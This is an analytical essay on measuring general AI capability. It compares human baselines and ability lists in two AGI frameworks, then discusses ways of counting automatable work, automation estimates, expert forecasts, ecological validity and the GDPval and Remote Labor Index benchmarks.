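A *human baseline* is the set of scores that a specified group of people gets on the same tasks as the AI system. Burnell and colleagues want a sample broad enough to capture the full range of human ability, but they require participants to have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, because the knowledge and skills adults need usually depend on some formal education.

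A higher minimum level of education for the comparison sample would lower a system's percentile. If scores on a reasoning test in the secondary-educated sample follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a system that scores 70 is at the 84th percentile. If university graduates average 70, the same system is at the 50th percentile among them. A company could truthfully report either figure.

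Sample size matters most for the highest and lowest percentiles. In a sample of 200 people, only about two are above the 99th percentile, so one top scorer having an unusually good or bad day could move the cut-off. Burnell and colleagues say that even a 99th-percentile score in every faculty would call for further scrutiny, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

They also describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but few people would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would be ($0.5^{10}$). If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one in 11 would be. A system could therefore score below the median in some faculties and still be as versatile as most of the people in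 the sample.

The baseline in *A Definition of AGI* is less consistent. The speed tasks use the average well-educated adult as the standard, but the science exams require a grade that about one in five test-takers gets, and someone at the 60th percentile on Raven's matrices gets only half of the induction points. The paper accepts that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. It reports no total for any actual person, so a typical graduate might score 95% or 75%, and GPT-5's 57% is much closer to the second figure.

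### Where the two lists differ

The lists overlap heavily on memory, reasoning and perception. They differ much more on other abilities:

| Ability | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A full domain | Not a faculty, but worth measuring on every task |
| Metacognition | No domain of its own; 4 points for avoiding hallucinations | A full faculty, including knowing one's limits, judging confidence and correcting errors |
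| Social cognition | 2 points for theory of mind, with some empathy and emotion recognition in other tasks | A full faculty, including cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception |
| Attention | Mostly part of working memory | A full faculty |
| Learning | Mostly part of long-term memory storage | A full faculty with six kinds of learning |
| Mathematics | A full domain | Part of reasoning and problem solving |

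Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten-faculty profile because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still consider it important, since a self-driving car, for example, has to notice a hazard in time. Hendrycks and colleagues count a model's long "thinking" time against it, so a slow but accurate system can lose up to 10 points in their battery. The same slowness might not affect its profile under Burnell and colleagues' framework.

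Metacognition shows how much the choice of list can matter. A system that rarely invents facts but badly misjudges which long tasks it can finish could earn all 4 points for avoiding hallucinations in one battery and have a serious weakness in a whole faculty in the other.

The two teams also disagree about how a system may achieve its results. Suppose an assistant saves notes to a file and consults them two days later. Hendrycks and colleagues require graders to disable external tools in the memory tests, and they don't accept database lookup as a substitute for integrated memory. Burnell and colleagues focus on what a system can do, not how, so they would test the assistant with its built-in tools and could give it credit. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its *harness*, the software around it, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. They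 also point out that a history quiz with web access measures searching rather than memory. They suggest settling such cases test by test and giving the human participants the same tools.

### Are human abilities the right units for machines?

CHC theory groups abilities that are correlated among people. Transcribing speech and telling whether two nonsense words rhyme belong to the same broad ability, so a person who does one well is more likely to do the other well. This may not hold for a machine, because its skills have a different origin.

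*A Definition of AGI* concedes part of this. Reasoning tests predict how well people do on many other mental tests, but the paper says the correlation need not hold for AI systems, so it gives reasoning the same weight as every other domain. The groupings of abilities may not carry over to AI systems either, because factor analysis derives them from such correlations.

GPT-5's scores seem to depend more on the type of data than on the CHC ability being tested. In auditory processing, it got full marks for transcribing speech, including speech with background noise, and nothing for the tasks on rhymes and word sounds. In working memory, it got full marks for text, nothing for sound and 1 point of 4 for images. In speed, it got 3 points of 10, for reading, writing and arithmetic, and the paper attributes the missing seven to slow handling of images and sound. This pattern is only a hint, because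 two models from one company are far too few for a factor analysis.

A proper check would apply factor analysis to the scores of many different AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Ilić and Gignac (2024) and by Ren and colleagues (2024) that found a strong correlation between many capabilities and the amount of computing used in training. That correlation could produce a general factor for machines, but the factor would reflect the size of the training run, and a designer would learn little from it about whether memory and attention are separate abilities in a machine. A new training method could also break the pattern within a year, while the structure of human abilities changes much more slowly.

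Factor analysis is also limited because it can only detect differences between people. If everyone in a sample can count the fingers on a hand, their scores don't vary and the test contributes nothing to any factor. Yet machines often lack simple skills that nearly all adults share. The battery includes finger-counting, but a designer has to think of such tasks without help from the correlations. Studies of patients, which Burnell and colleagues also draw on, can help, although this evidence still comes from human brains. Some people with amnesia can learn new skills but not new facts, which reveals two abilities that look like one in most healthy people.

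A designer can limit the damage from wrong groupings by testing every narrow ability directly, as *A Definition of AGI* mostly does. Wrong groupings then distort the weights but don't hide failures. The risk is greater where the battery skips tests. For example, a system that passes physics and chemistry gets full marks for science without being tested on biology. It is safer to assume that an educated adult who passes those two subjects also knows biology than to assume the same of a machine.

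### Other objections and the replies to them

Even if memory and reasoning are sensible categories for machines, a test of them designed for people may measure something else in a machine, which is a problem of construct validity. Asking someone to repeat six items in order tests working memory because people easily lose track of them. For a language model, the items remain in the prompt. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for textual working memory. GPT-5 was much better with long documents, but that improvement appeared in the reading score.

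Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their named datasets don't fully cover the abilities behind them, so they define tasks and let graders use better tests. They keep image generation as a proxy for turning abstract ideas into something visual, even though an AI computes a picture directly while a person has to imagine it or use drawing tools. This ability is reasonable to value, but it isn't clear that a well-educated adult could pass, since full marks also require generating short videos.

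Burnell and colleagues list construct validity, poor tasks and the randomness of AI output among the main sources of uncertainty in scores. They want every score to come with an estimate of that uncertainty. Varied formats and held-out questions should help, but several tests can share the same flaw.

A broader objection is that both lists measure how human a system is, when an AGI might not need abilities such as working memory or forgetting. Burnell and colleagues include forgetting because it keeps storage and retrieval efficient. Hendrycks and colleagues reply to the objection that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues concede that some human abilities probably don't matter for machines, and they note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They call their list a starting point and expect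 to revise it.

That modesty is hard to reconcile with their claim that lagging in even one faculty rules out human-level generality. If some faculties are irrelevant to machines, lagging in those would show only that the system differs from people. Burnell and colleagues argue that a weak faculty will probably leave the system unable to do some real task that most people can do. This can be tested, but they say the research has yet to be done.

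### What each list leaves out by design

Both lists omit most of what a body can do. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than sensors and limbs. Burnell and colleagues include motor control under generation but leave touch, smell and temperature out of the detailed list for now.

Burnell and colleagues also exclude a system's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, their social faculty includes the ability to deceive, but whether a system is inclined to deceive is a matter for separate safety tests. They don't make creativity a separate faculty because people disagree about how to judge it, but they include some of the abilities behind it, such as switching between ways of thinking.

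The specialist knowledge people use in their jobs is only a small part of either scheme. *A Definition of AGI* deliberately leaves out economically valuable know-how and says its score doesn't directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues list legal, medical and financial knowledge under memory, but they say anyone deploying a system still needs to test it on the actual work.

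## Counting tasks or counting whole jobs

Before testing a system on people's actual work, a designer has to decide what counts as one unit of work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it doesn't specify whether "most" is measured in tasks, hours, wages or occupations.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations, all working the same hours. Each occupation consists of 20 tasks that take equal time. There are 60 clerks earning $30,000 each, 25 analysts earning $80,000 and 15 managers earning $120,000. An AI system outperforms people at all 20 of the clerks' tasks, 19 of the analysts' and 4 of the managers'.

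| What the tester counts | Share the system can do | Most? |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on tasks it does better | 87% | Yes |
| Pay for those hours | 72.5% | Yes |
| Workers whose whole job it can do | 60% | Yes |
| Pay of those workers | 32% | No |
| Occupations it can do in full | 1 of 3 | No |

The words "economically valuable" suggest weighting by pay, but that still leaves a choice between 72.5% and 32%. "Highly autonomous" suggests counting whole jobs. A 2026 column in Infobae treats valuable work and autonomy as two separate parts of the definition. If a system does 19 of an analyst's 20 tasks, while a person does the last one and assembles the results, the system can reasonably be described as doing valuable work, but it is hard to call it highly autonomous.

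OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since published new principles for the company. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

### How a database divides jobs into tasks

Most researchers who count tasks get their list from O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a US Department of Labor database covering hundreds of occupations. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) describes entries ranging from broad activities that many jobs share, such as analysing data or scheduling work, to detailed tasks found in only one occupation.

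O*NET also rates how much each broad activity matters in each occupation. Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023) used O*NET's ratings of 41 activities, on a scale from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). These ratings are useful, but they can't replace hours or wages as weights, because signing off a company's accounts and preparing them could both rate a 5 even if the first takes ten minutes and the second takes two weeks.

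The number of occupations depends partly on convention. To add data on employment and earnings, Pew Research Center had to match O*NET's 873 detailed occupations to 485 broader ones in a government survey. A system that could do everything in one broad category might therefore get credit for one occupation or several, depending on the list.

Job descriptions also leave out what employers take for granted. Prunty and colleagues point out that O*NET's list of skills emphasises what distinguishes adult workers from one another, not the basic abilities that nearly all adults share. Factor analysis also tends to miss these shared abilities, which a machine may lack. Prunty and colleagues instead asked 410 employees in six fields how much each of 18 basic capabilities matters for their work, and compared the answers with the capabilities of six AI systems. The resulting score is good for choosing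 where to run a trial. It can't show that a system is good enough for a task, because the employees rated the relative importance of each capability, not the level required.

### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9%, in a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The estimates differ mainly because Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations, while the OECD study looked at the tasks within individual jobs.

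Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, using O*NET's task descriptions. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET ratings of things that were hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied the model to 702 occupations. They counted everyone in an occupation as high risk if its predicted probability of automation was above 70%.

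Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn started from those same probabilities but added a survey in which individual workers reported what they did at work. They estimated how the probability varied with the reported tasks, then calculated a separate probability for each worker. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability, but only about a quarter of the clerks in the survey did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. In a 2017 follow-up, the three economists isolated the effect of this step. The share of US jobs at high risk was 38% when they used only occupations and 9% when they added individual tasks.

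The 70% cut-off magnifies the difference. Suppose half the people in an occupation have a risk of 95% and half have a risk of 65%. The average is 80%, so an occupation-level count puts all of them at high risk, while an individual count includes only half. Individual data can also raise the total. If the two halves have risks of 75% and 45%, the average is 60%, so the occupation-level count includes no one, while the individual count includes half. In practice, the total fell because Frey and Osborne's model had put many occupations close to 0% or 100%, and the variety among workers moved their individual estimates towards the middle.

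Both estimates depend on the same 70 hand-made labels from the early 2010s, so the 9% does not reflect a more sceptical view of the technology. If those labels underestimated later AI systems, both figures are out of date. The comparison is still good evidence that people with the same job title do different work, and that a tester who samples one typical worker per occupation will miss much of that variation.

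### What "exposure" measures

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors looked at time saved instead of automation. They called a task *exposed* if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. Human raters and GPT-4 applied this test to O*NET's tasks. The paper estimated that around 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected.

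An exposed task can still need a person. If someone spends half their working hours on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take, they save a quarter of the week but still have to do every task. An exposure of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a system can do half the job, let alone that half the people in the occupation will lose their jobs.

Pew Research Center uses the word even more broadly, for activities that AI may either replace or aid, and says explicitly that it makes no finding about job losses. It also ranks occupations and labels the top quarter "most exposed". A quarter of occupations would get that label however capable the technology was, so the label doesn't measure how much a system can do.

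Job losses so far look much smaller than the exposure figures. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed adults in which about 3% had lost a job to AI. Another 6% had gotten jobs created by AI, and 9% had received promotions linked to it, between 2023 and 2026. The 3% is probably too low, because a poll of employed adults leaves out anyone who lost a job and is still out of work.

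Other researchers measure exposure by matching people's conversations with AI models to O*NET tasks. Prunty and colleagues object that this only captures how people already use today's systems. They also distrust ratings of what AI could do, because experts are poor at predicting how unfamiliar systems will perform.

### Two systems that both score 95%

A designer can avoid these predictions by giving a system the tasks and grading its work. The average score still won't reveal whether it can do a job. Suppose a job has 20 tasks and all of them are necessary. System A always succeeds at 19 and always fails at the twentieth. System B has a 95% chance of success at each task, and its failures are independent of one another. Both automate 95% of tasks on average, but System A never completes the job, while System B completes it about 36% of the time:

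$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

To complete the whole job 95% of the time, System B would need a success rate of about 99.7% on each task.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures success rates on individual tasks, using more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough.

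Twenty such tasks add up to 30 hours of human work, most of a working week. If failures were independent, a system with a 70% success rate per task would complete all 20 less than once in 1,000 attempts. A system with an 88% success rate would do so 8% of the time, and one with a 97% success rate would do so 54% of the time, about seven times as often.

The formula makes the strong assumption that failures are independent. If a system's failures come mostly from a few jobs in which it misunderstands the client and gets everything wrong, it will complete the whole job more often than the formula predicts. The chance to correct mistakes matters even more. If someone catches every failure and System B gets one fresh attempt at each failed task, its success rate per task rises to 99.75%, and it completes the job 95% of the time. But catching every failure is demanding, and any claim based on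 that 95% has to mention the person who does it.

People also make mistakes. A worker who succeeds at each task 98% of the time would complete all 20 only 67% of the time. A fair test should therefore compare the system's completion rate with that of people doing the same job under the same rules for checking and retrying.

### When tasks multiply

Economists call the reasoning behind these examples the O-ring argument, after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Michael Kremer set it out in 1993. If $q_i$ is the quality of the work on task $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the value of the finished product is proportional to

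$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

and not to the sum of the qualities. A sum lets a system compensate for failing at one task by doing the others well. In a product, a zero anywhere makes the whole thing worthless.

When the qualities of tasks multiply, the remaining human tasks also become more valuable as machines improve. For example, a report's value might be the quality of its research times the quality of its final check. If the research has a quality of 0.5, a person who raises the quality of the check from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.05 to the report's value. If AI raises the quality of the research to 1, the same improvement adds 0.1. Someone who no longer has to do the research also has more time for the check. A worker can therefore end up better paid after a system takes over most of the tasks in their job.

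The formula is stricter than most jobs, which can still get done when some tasks are done badly. A doctor who writes poor notes can still treat patients, and an office can still function after a badly planned meeting. A designer should find out which tasks a job can't do without and require those, while letting good work on some of the other tasks make up for bad work on the rest.

### From code to released software

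Software development is an unusually good place to test how far gains on one task carry through to the finished product, because code-hosting sites record every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest such site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to include undetected AI users.

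There were three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The figures below are for developers who adopted all three.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
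| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

The gain is 180% when measured in commits but 30% when measured in releases. Even the increase in releases may overstate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, but the data are not enough to tell which.

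Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra review.

A simplified version of their model shows what 0.25 implies. Let $X$ be the amount of code and $H$ the amount of human review, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight:

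$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%, because review is then the only limit.

The study is observational, and developers who adopt a tool may be about to start a busy period anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI and by comparing activity before adoption. Their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, and they warn that the numbers may not apply to other kinds of work. The study also measures people working with AI, so it can't show what a system could do alone. Still, it gives a designer a good reason to test whether a coding system can get software reviewed, fixed and released as well as write the code.

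### Regrouping the tasks

The O-ring argument treats a job as a fixed bundle of tasks, but employers can change the bundle. Suppose 20 people each do the same 20 equally long tasks, and System A takes over 19 of them. It can't do anyone's whole job, but the firm can give everyone's remaining task to one person. If demand for the product stays the same, that person can do all the remaining human work in a firm that used to need 20 people, although a count of fully automated jobs would still be zero.

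This only works if the last task can be cleanly separated from the others. A lawyer can't easily argue a case in court after someone else has done all the preparation, because preparing the case is how she learns it. Handing work over also takes time and causes mistakes. Even when the tasks can be separated, lower costs may increase demand so much that the firm keeps more than one person.

Economists have begun to model how automation reshapes occupations. Demirer and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) on how it changes which tasks go together and how much expertise they need. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, says AI could hollow out jobs, gradually reshape them, create new ones or do all three at once. Counting whole jobs as they exist today is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a system can replace a worker, but a poor way to predict how many workers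 an employer will want.

### Two survey questions, decades apart

The choice of unit also changes what experts predict. AI Impacts (2022), a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys estimate the year by which researchers collectively give each milestone a 50% chance of happening.

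| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 occupation date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported it as 122 years away. The 2022 and 2023 occupation dates appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The newest dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, giving 1,580 respondents. AI has progressed rapidly for nearly two years since they gave both dates, and the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

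The later date for occupations is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so once AI can do every task, it can do every occupation. The occupation milestone should, if anything, come earlier, because it allows a different machine for each job. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so individual researchers didn't contradict themselves, but the two groups' forecasts can't both be right.

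*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may well have assumed this, but the definition requires only that people *could* build the machines. In its 2022 description of the task milestone, AI Impacts also told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

A better explanation may be that respondents think of different work when answering the two questions. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked respondents about particular ones, including a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone asked about "every task" may think of typical tasks and overlook the difficult ones. According to Portfolio, the survey's researchers say the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definitions and question wording may account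 for part of it.

The exact years also depend on the analysis. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a probability curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. These choices might shift a date by some years, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of more than half a century that has appeared in all four surveys.

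Asking about a share of tasks makes it easier to see the ones that are hard to automate. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey at three AI conferences in 2018 that asked when AI would be able to automate given percentages of the tasks people do for pay. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years, so the step from 90% to 99% was expected to take as long as reaching 90%. If the remaining tasks are spread across most occupations, few whole jobs would be automatable at the 90% mark.

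In a newer survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), over half of the staff at Anthropic, an AI company, expected AI to be capable of 80% or more of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expected this for their own jobs. The two groups do very different work, so both could be right. These answers don't show whether the remaining 20% is essential to the job.

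### Matching the unit to the claim

Each unit is right for some claims, and the figure needs some extra information to be useful.

| Claim | What to count | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can speed up much of people's work | Exposed tasks, weighted by hours | How much time it saves on each |
| AI can do most paid work | Tasks it completes, weighted by pay | Success rates, and who checks the results |
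| AI can replace a worker | Whole jobs, from start to finish | How often people complete the same job |
| AI raises an industry's output | Finished products | Their quality and how much people use them |

A tester applying the charter's definition should report both pay-weighted figures from the invented economy. Weighted by pay, the system can do 72.5% of the work when someone else divides it up, and 32% as complete jobs. Because the definition says "highly autonomous", the 32% figure is the better test of whether the system meets it. The 72.5% figure is more useful to an employer who is willing to reorganise.

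Testing every task in an occupation is expensive, so designers usually test single pieces of work, as in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, or complete freelance projects, as in the Remote Labor Index. A tester who uses either to support a claim about whole jobs should list the tasks each job requires and mark the ones that weren't tested. If a system passes 12 of an occupation's 20 required tasks and the other eight weren't tested, the evidence supports a claim about those 12 tasks but doesn't show whether the system can do the whole job.

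## Making the sample resemble real work

After deciding what to count, a designer still has to choose particular pieces of work for the battery, such as one firm's spreadsheet or one client's logo. The extent to which the results carry over to ordinary work is called ecological validity, and psychologists were debating it long before anyone tested a language model.

In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik objected that his colleagues tested many people but often put them all in the same artificial situation. He argued that a researcher who wants to generalise across situations has to sample situations as well as people, an approach he called representative design. In one study, an experimenter interrupted a student at random moments of her day over several weeks and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates were very accurate. A laboratory test with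 a few cardboard discs couldn't have measured accuracy in daily life, however many students took it. Brunswik used "ecological validity" only for how reliably a cue indicates something in a given environment, and later psychologists broadened the term.

Neuropsychologists took up the idea because they need to know whether a patient who passes a test at a desk can manage at home. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal-lobe damage who did well on most standard tests but struggled with a simple list of shopping errands. Neuropsychologists now distinguish *verisimilitude*, which is how closely a test resembles daily life, from *veridicality*, which is how well its scores predict daily life. Realism doesn't guarantee good prediction, and an unrealistic test, such as one with symbols on cards, can still predict well.

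Ecological validity is also one of the six principles that Morris and colleagues set for any definition of AGI. They accept that following it may mean giving up measures that are easy to automate. They expect open-ended and interactive tasks to be harder to score but more valid than traditional AI benchmarks or adapted intelligence tests. They also apply the principle to the human baseline. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a human driver who has modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative.

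### From a setting to a score

A tester starts by defining the setting: who does the work, for whom, with what tools, and when it counts as finished. The next step is a *sampling frame*, the list from which the tester draws tasks. For an insurance office, this could be every job that staff closed last year. Suppose there were 10,000, and an AI system would succeed at them as follows:

| Kind of job | Number | Total hours | System's success rate |
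|---|---|---|---|
| Routine queries | 6,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Standard claims | 3,000 | 3,000 | 80% |
| Disputed claims | 1,000 | 8,000 | 30% |

The system can do 84% of the jobs, but these account for only 48% of the hours. A random draw of 100 jobs would include about ten disputed claims, too few to measure the success rate on the work that takes up most of the staff's time. The standard error of that rate would be about 14 percentage points. If the tester instead draws 50 disputed claims, 30 standard ones and 20 queries, the standard error falls to about 6 points. The tester then has to weight the three results by their shares in the sampling frame, because the sample no longer matches it.

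The tasks should keep their real inputs and constraints, such as a customer's confusing email, a missing attachment or irrelevant files in the folder, because dealing with these is part of the work. The tester should also record the conditions of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists access method, settings, tools and computing budget among the things to specify.

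Some tasks can't be included, perhaps because they involve confidential files or phone calls. If a system passes 70% of the eligible tasks, and those make up 40% of the work, its success rate on all the work could be anywhere from 28% to 88%. Only evidence about the excluded tasks can narrow that range.

The last step is to check the scores against real outcomes. The insurer could use the system on new claims for three months and record how many results supervisors accept unchanged and how many claims customers reopen. If the kinds of claims that scored well in testing also go well in practice, the battery has some veridicality. Evaluators often skip this evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred measures and only 15% covered both.

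An organisation can follow much of this procedure with its own work. Epoch AI, a research institute, built a battery from tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded AI systems by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This is the share of points they earned on a marking scheme, not the share of tasks they finished. The battery closely matches the work of one research institute, but a claim of generality needs tasks from a much wider range of work.

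### GDPval: tasks written by professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) selected occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose those with the highest total wages, provided at least 60% of an occupation's tasks were digital. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified tasks as digital or not, and the researchers weighted them by ratings from the O*NET database. This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

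Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. Completing a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Each task went through at least three human reviews.

Other experts in the occupation score a model by comparing its work with the professional's, without being told which is which. The blinding is imperfect because xAI's Grok model sometimes referred to itself by name. The published results come from 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so each model had 45 comparisons per occupation.

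Brunswik's objection applies to these 45 comparisons because they cover only five situations. If a model reliably wins half of an occupation's tasks and loses the rest, a random sample of five tasks estimates its win rate with a standard error of 22 percentage points, and adding graders doesn't reduce that error. The overall score is much more dependable than the score for any one occupation.

When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, which Patwardhan and colleagues described as approaching parity. Parity on this measure is above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If experts call 20% of comparisons a tie, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win 40%, lose 40% and score 60%.

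*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. It won 60% and tied 14%, so it was ahead however ties are counted. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, runs its own version of GDPval. When Brand and Burnham described that version, an AI judge compared models only with one another, so its scores didn't measure how any of them compared with people.

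GDPval tests a limited part of each occupation. It covers social workers and concierges, for example, but only the work they can hand over as text or a file. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out tasks that depend on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten know-how or communication with other people. The 220 tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks the paper counts.

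The requests also contain all the context a model needs, whereas people in an office often have to figure out some of it themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the missing context.

### The Remote Labor Index: projects that clients paid for

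To build the *Remote Labor Index*, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI mostly bought finished projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for an average of $41 each (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each project contains the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. One public example asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

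The team started with Upwork's list of 64 categories of work. They excluded projects that need physical labour, teamwork or conversation with the client, those whose results take time to appear, and those that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser. These rules left 43 categories, and the final 240 projects cover 23 of them. On average, a project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633. The medians were only 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects raise both averages.

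Evaluators ask whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI system's work, and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. At launch the best system, the agent Manus, scored 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published less than eight months after the launch, reports that Claude Fable 5 had raised the top score to 15.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

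Some of that rise comes from a better test setup. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise their drafts. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. The trend is still impressive, but it reflects changes in both the models and their harnesses.

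### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5 scored about 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index in the same season, so the gap between scores on the two benchmarks doesn't come from testing different models.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals write them from experience | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical work | Research and writing, in text or office files | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
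| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Evaluators' question | Whose work is better? | Would a client accept this in place of the freelancer's work? |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The grading standards probably explain little of the gap. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". If GDPval's graders judged only whether the work was acceptable, its scores would be higher and the gap wider.

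Length is a more plausible explanation, and Brand and Burnham mention it alongside models' weakness with images and sound. Models do win less often on longer GDPval tasks. But the Center for AI Safety later found that models' success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as the time a person needs increases. Models fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some coding projects that take people hours. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, at least on this index.

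The designers' practical decisions may also have widened the gap. The Remote Labor Index required work that displays in a browser, which excluded back-end programming, something models do comparatively well. GDPval left out proprietary software and communication, which removed work that may be harder for them. Each team had sensible reasons, but these exclusions could lower scores on the Remote Labor Index and raise them on GDPval.

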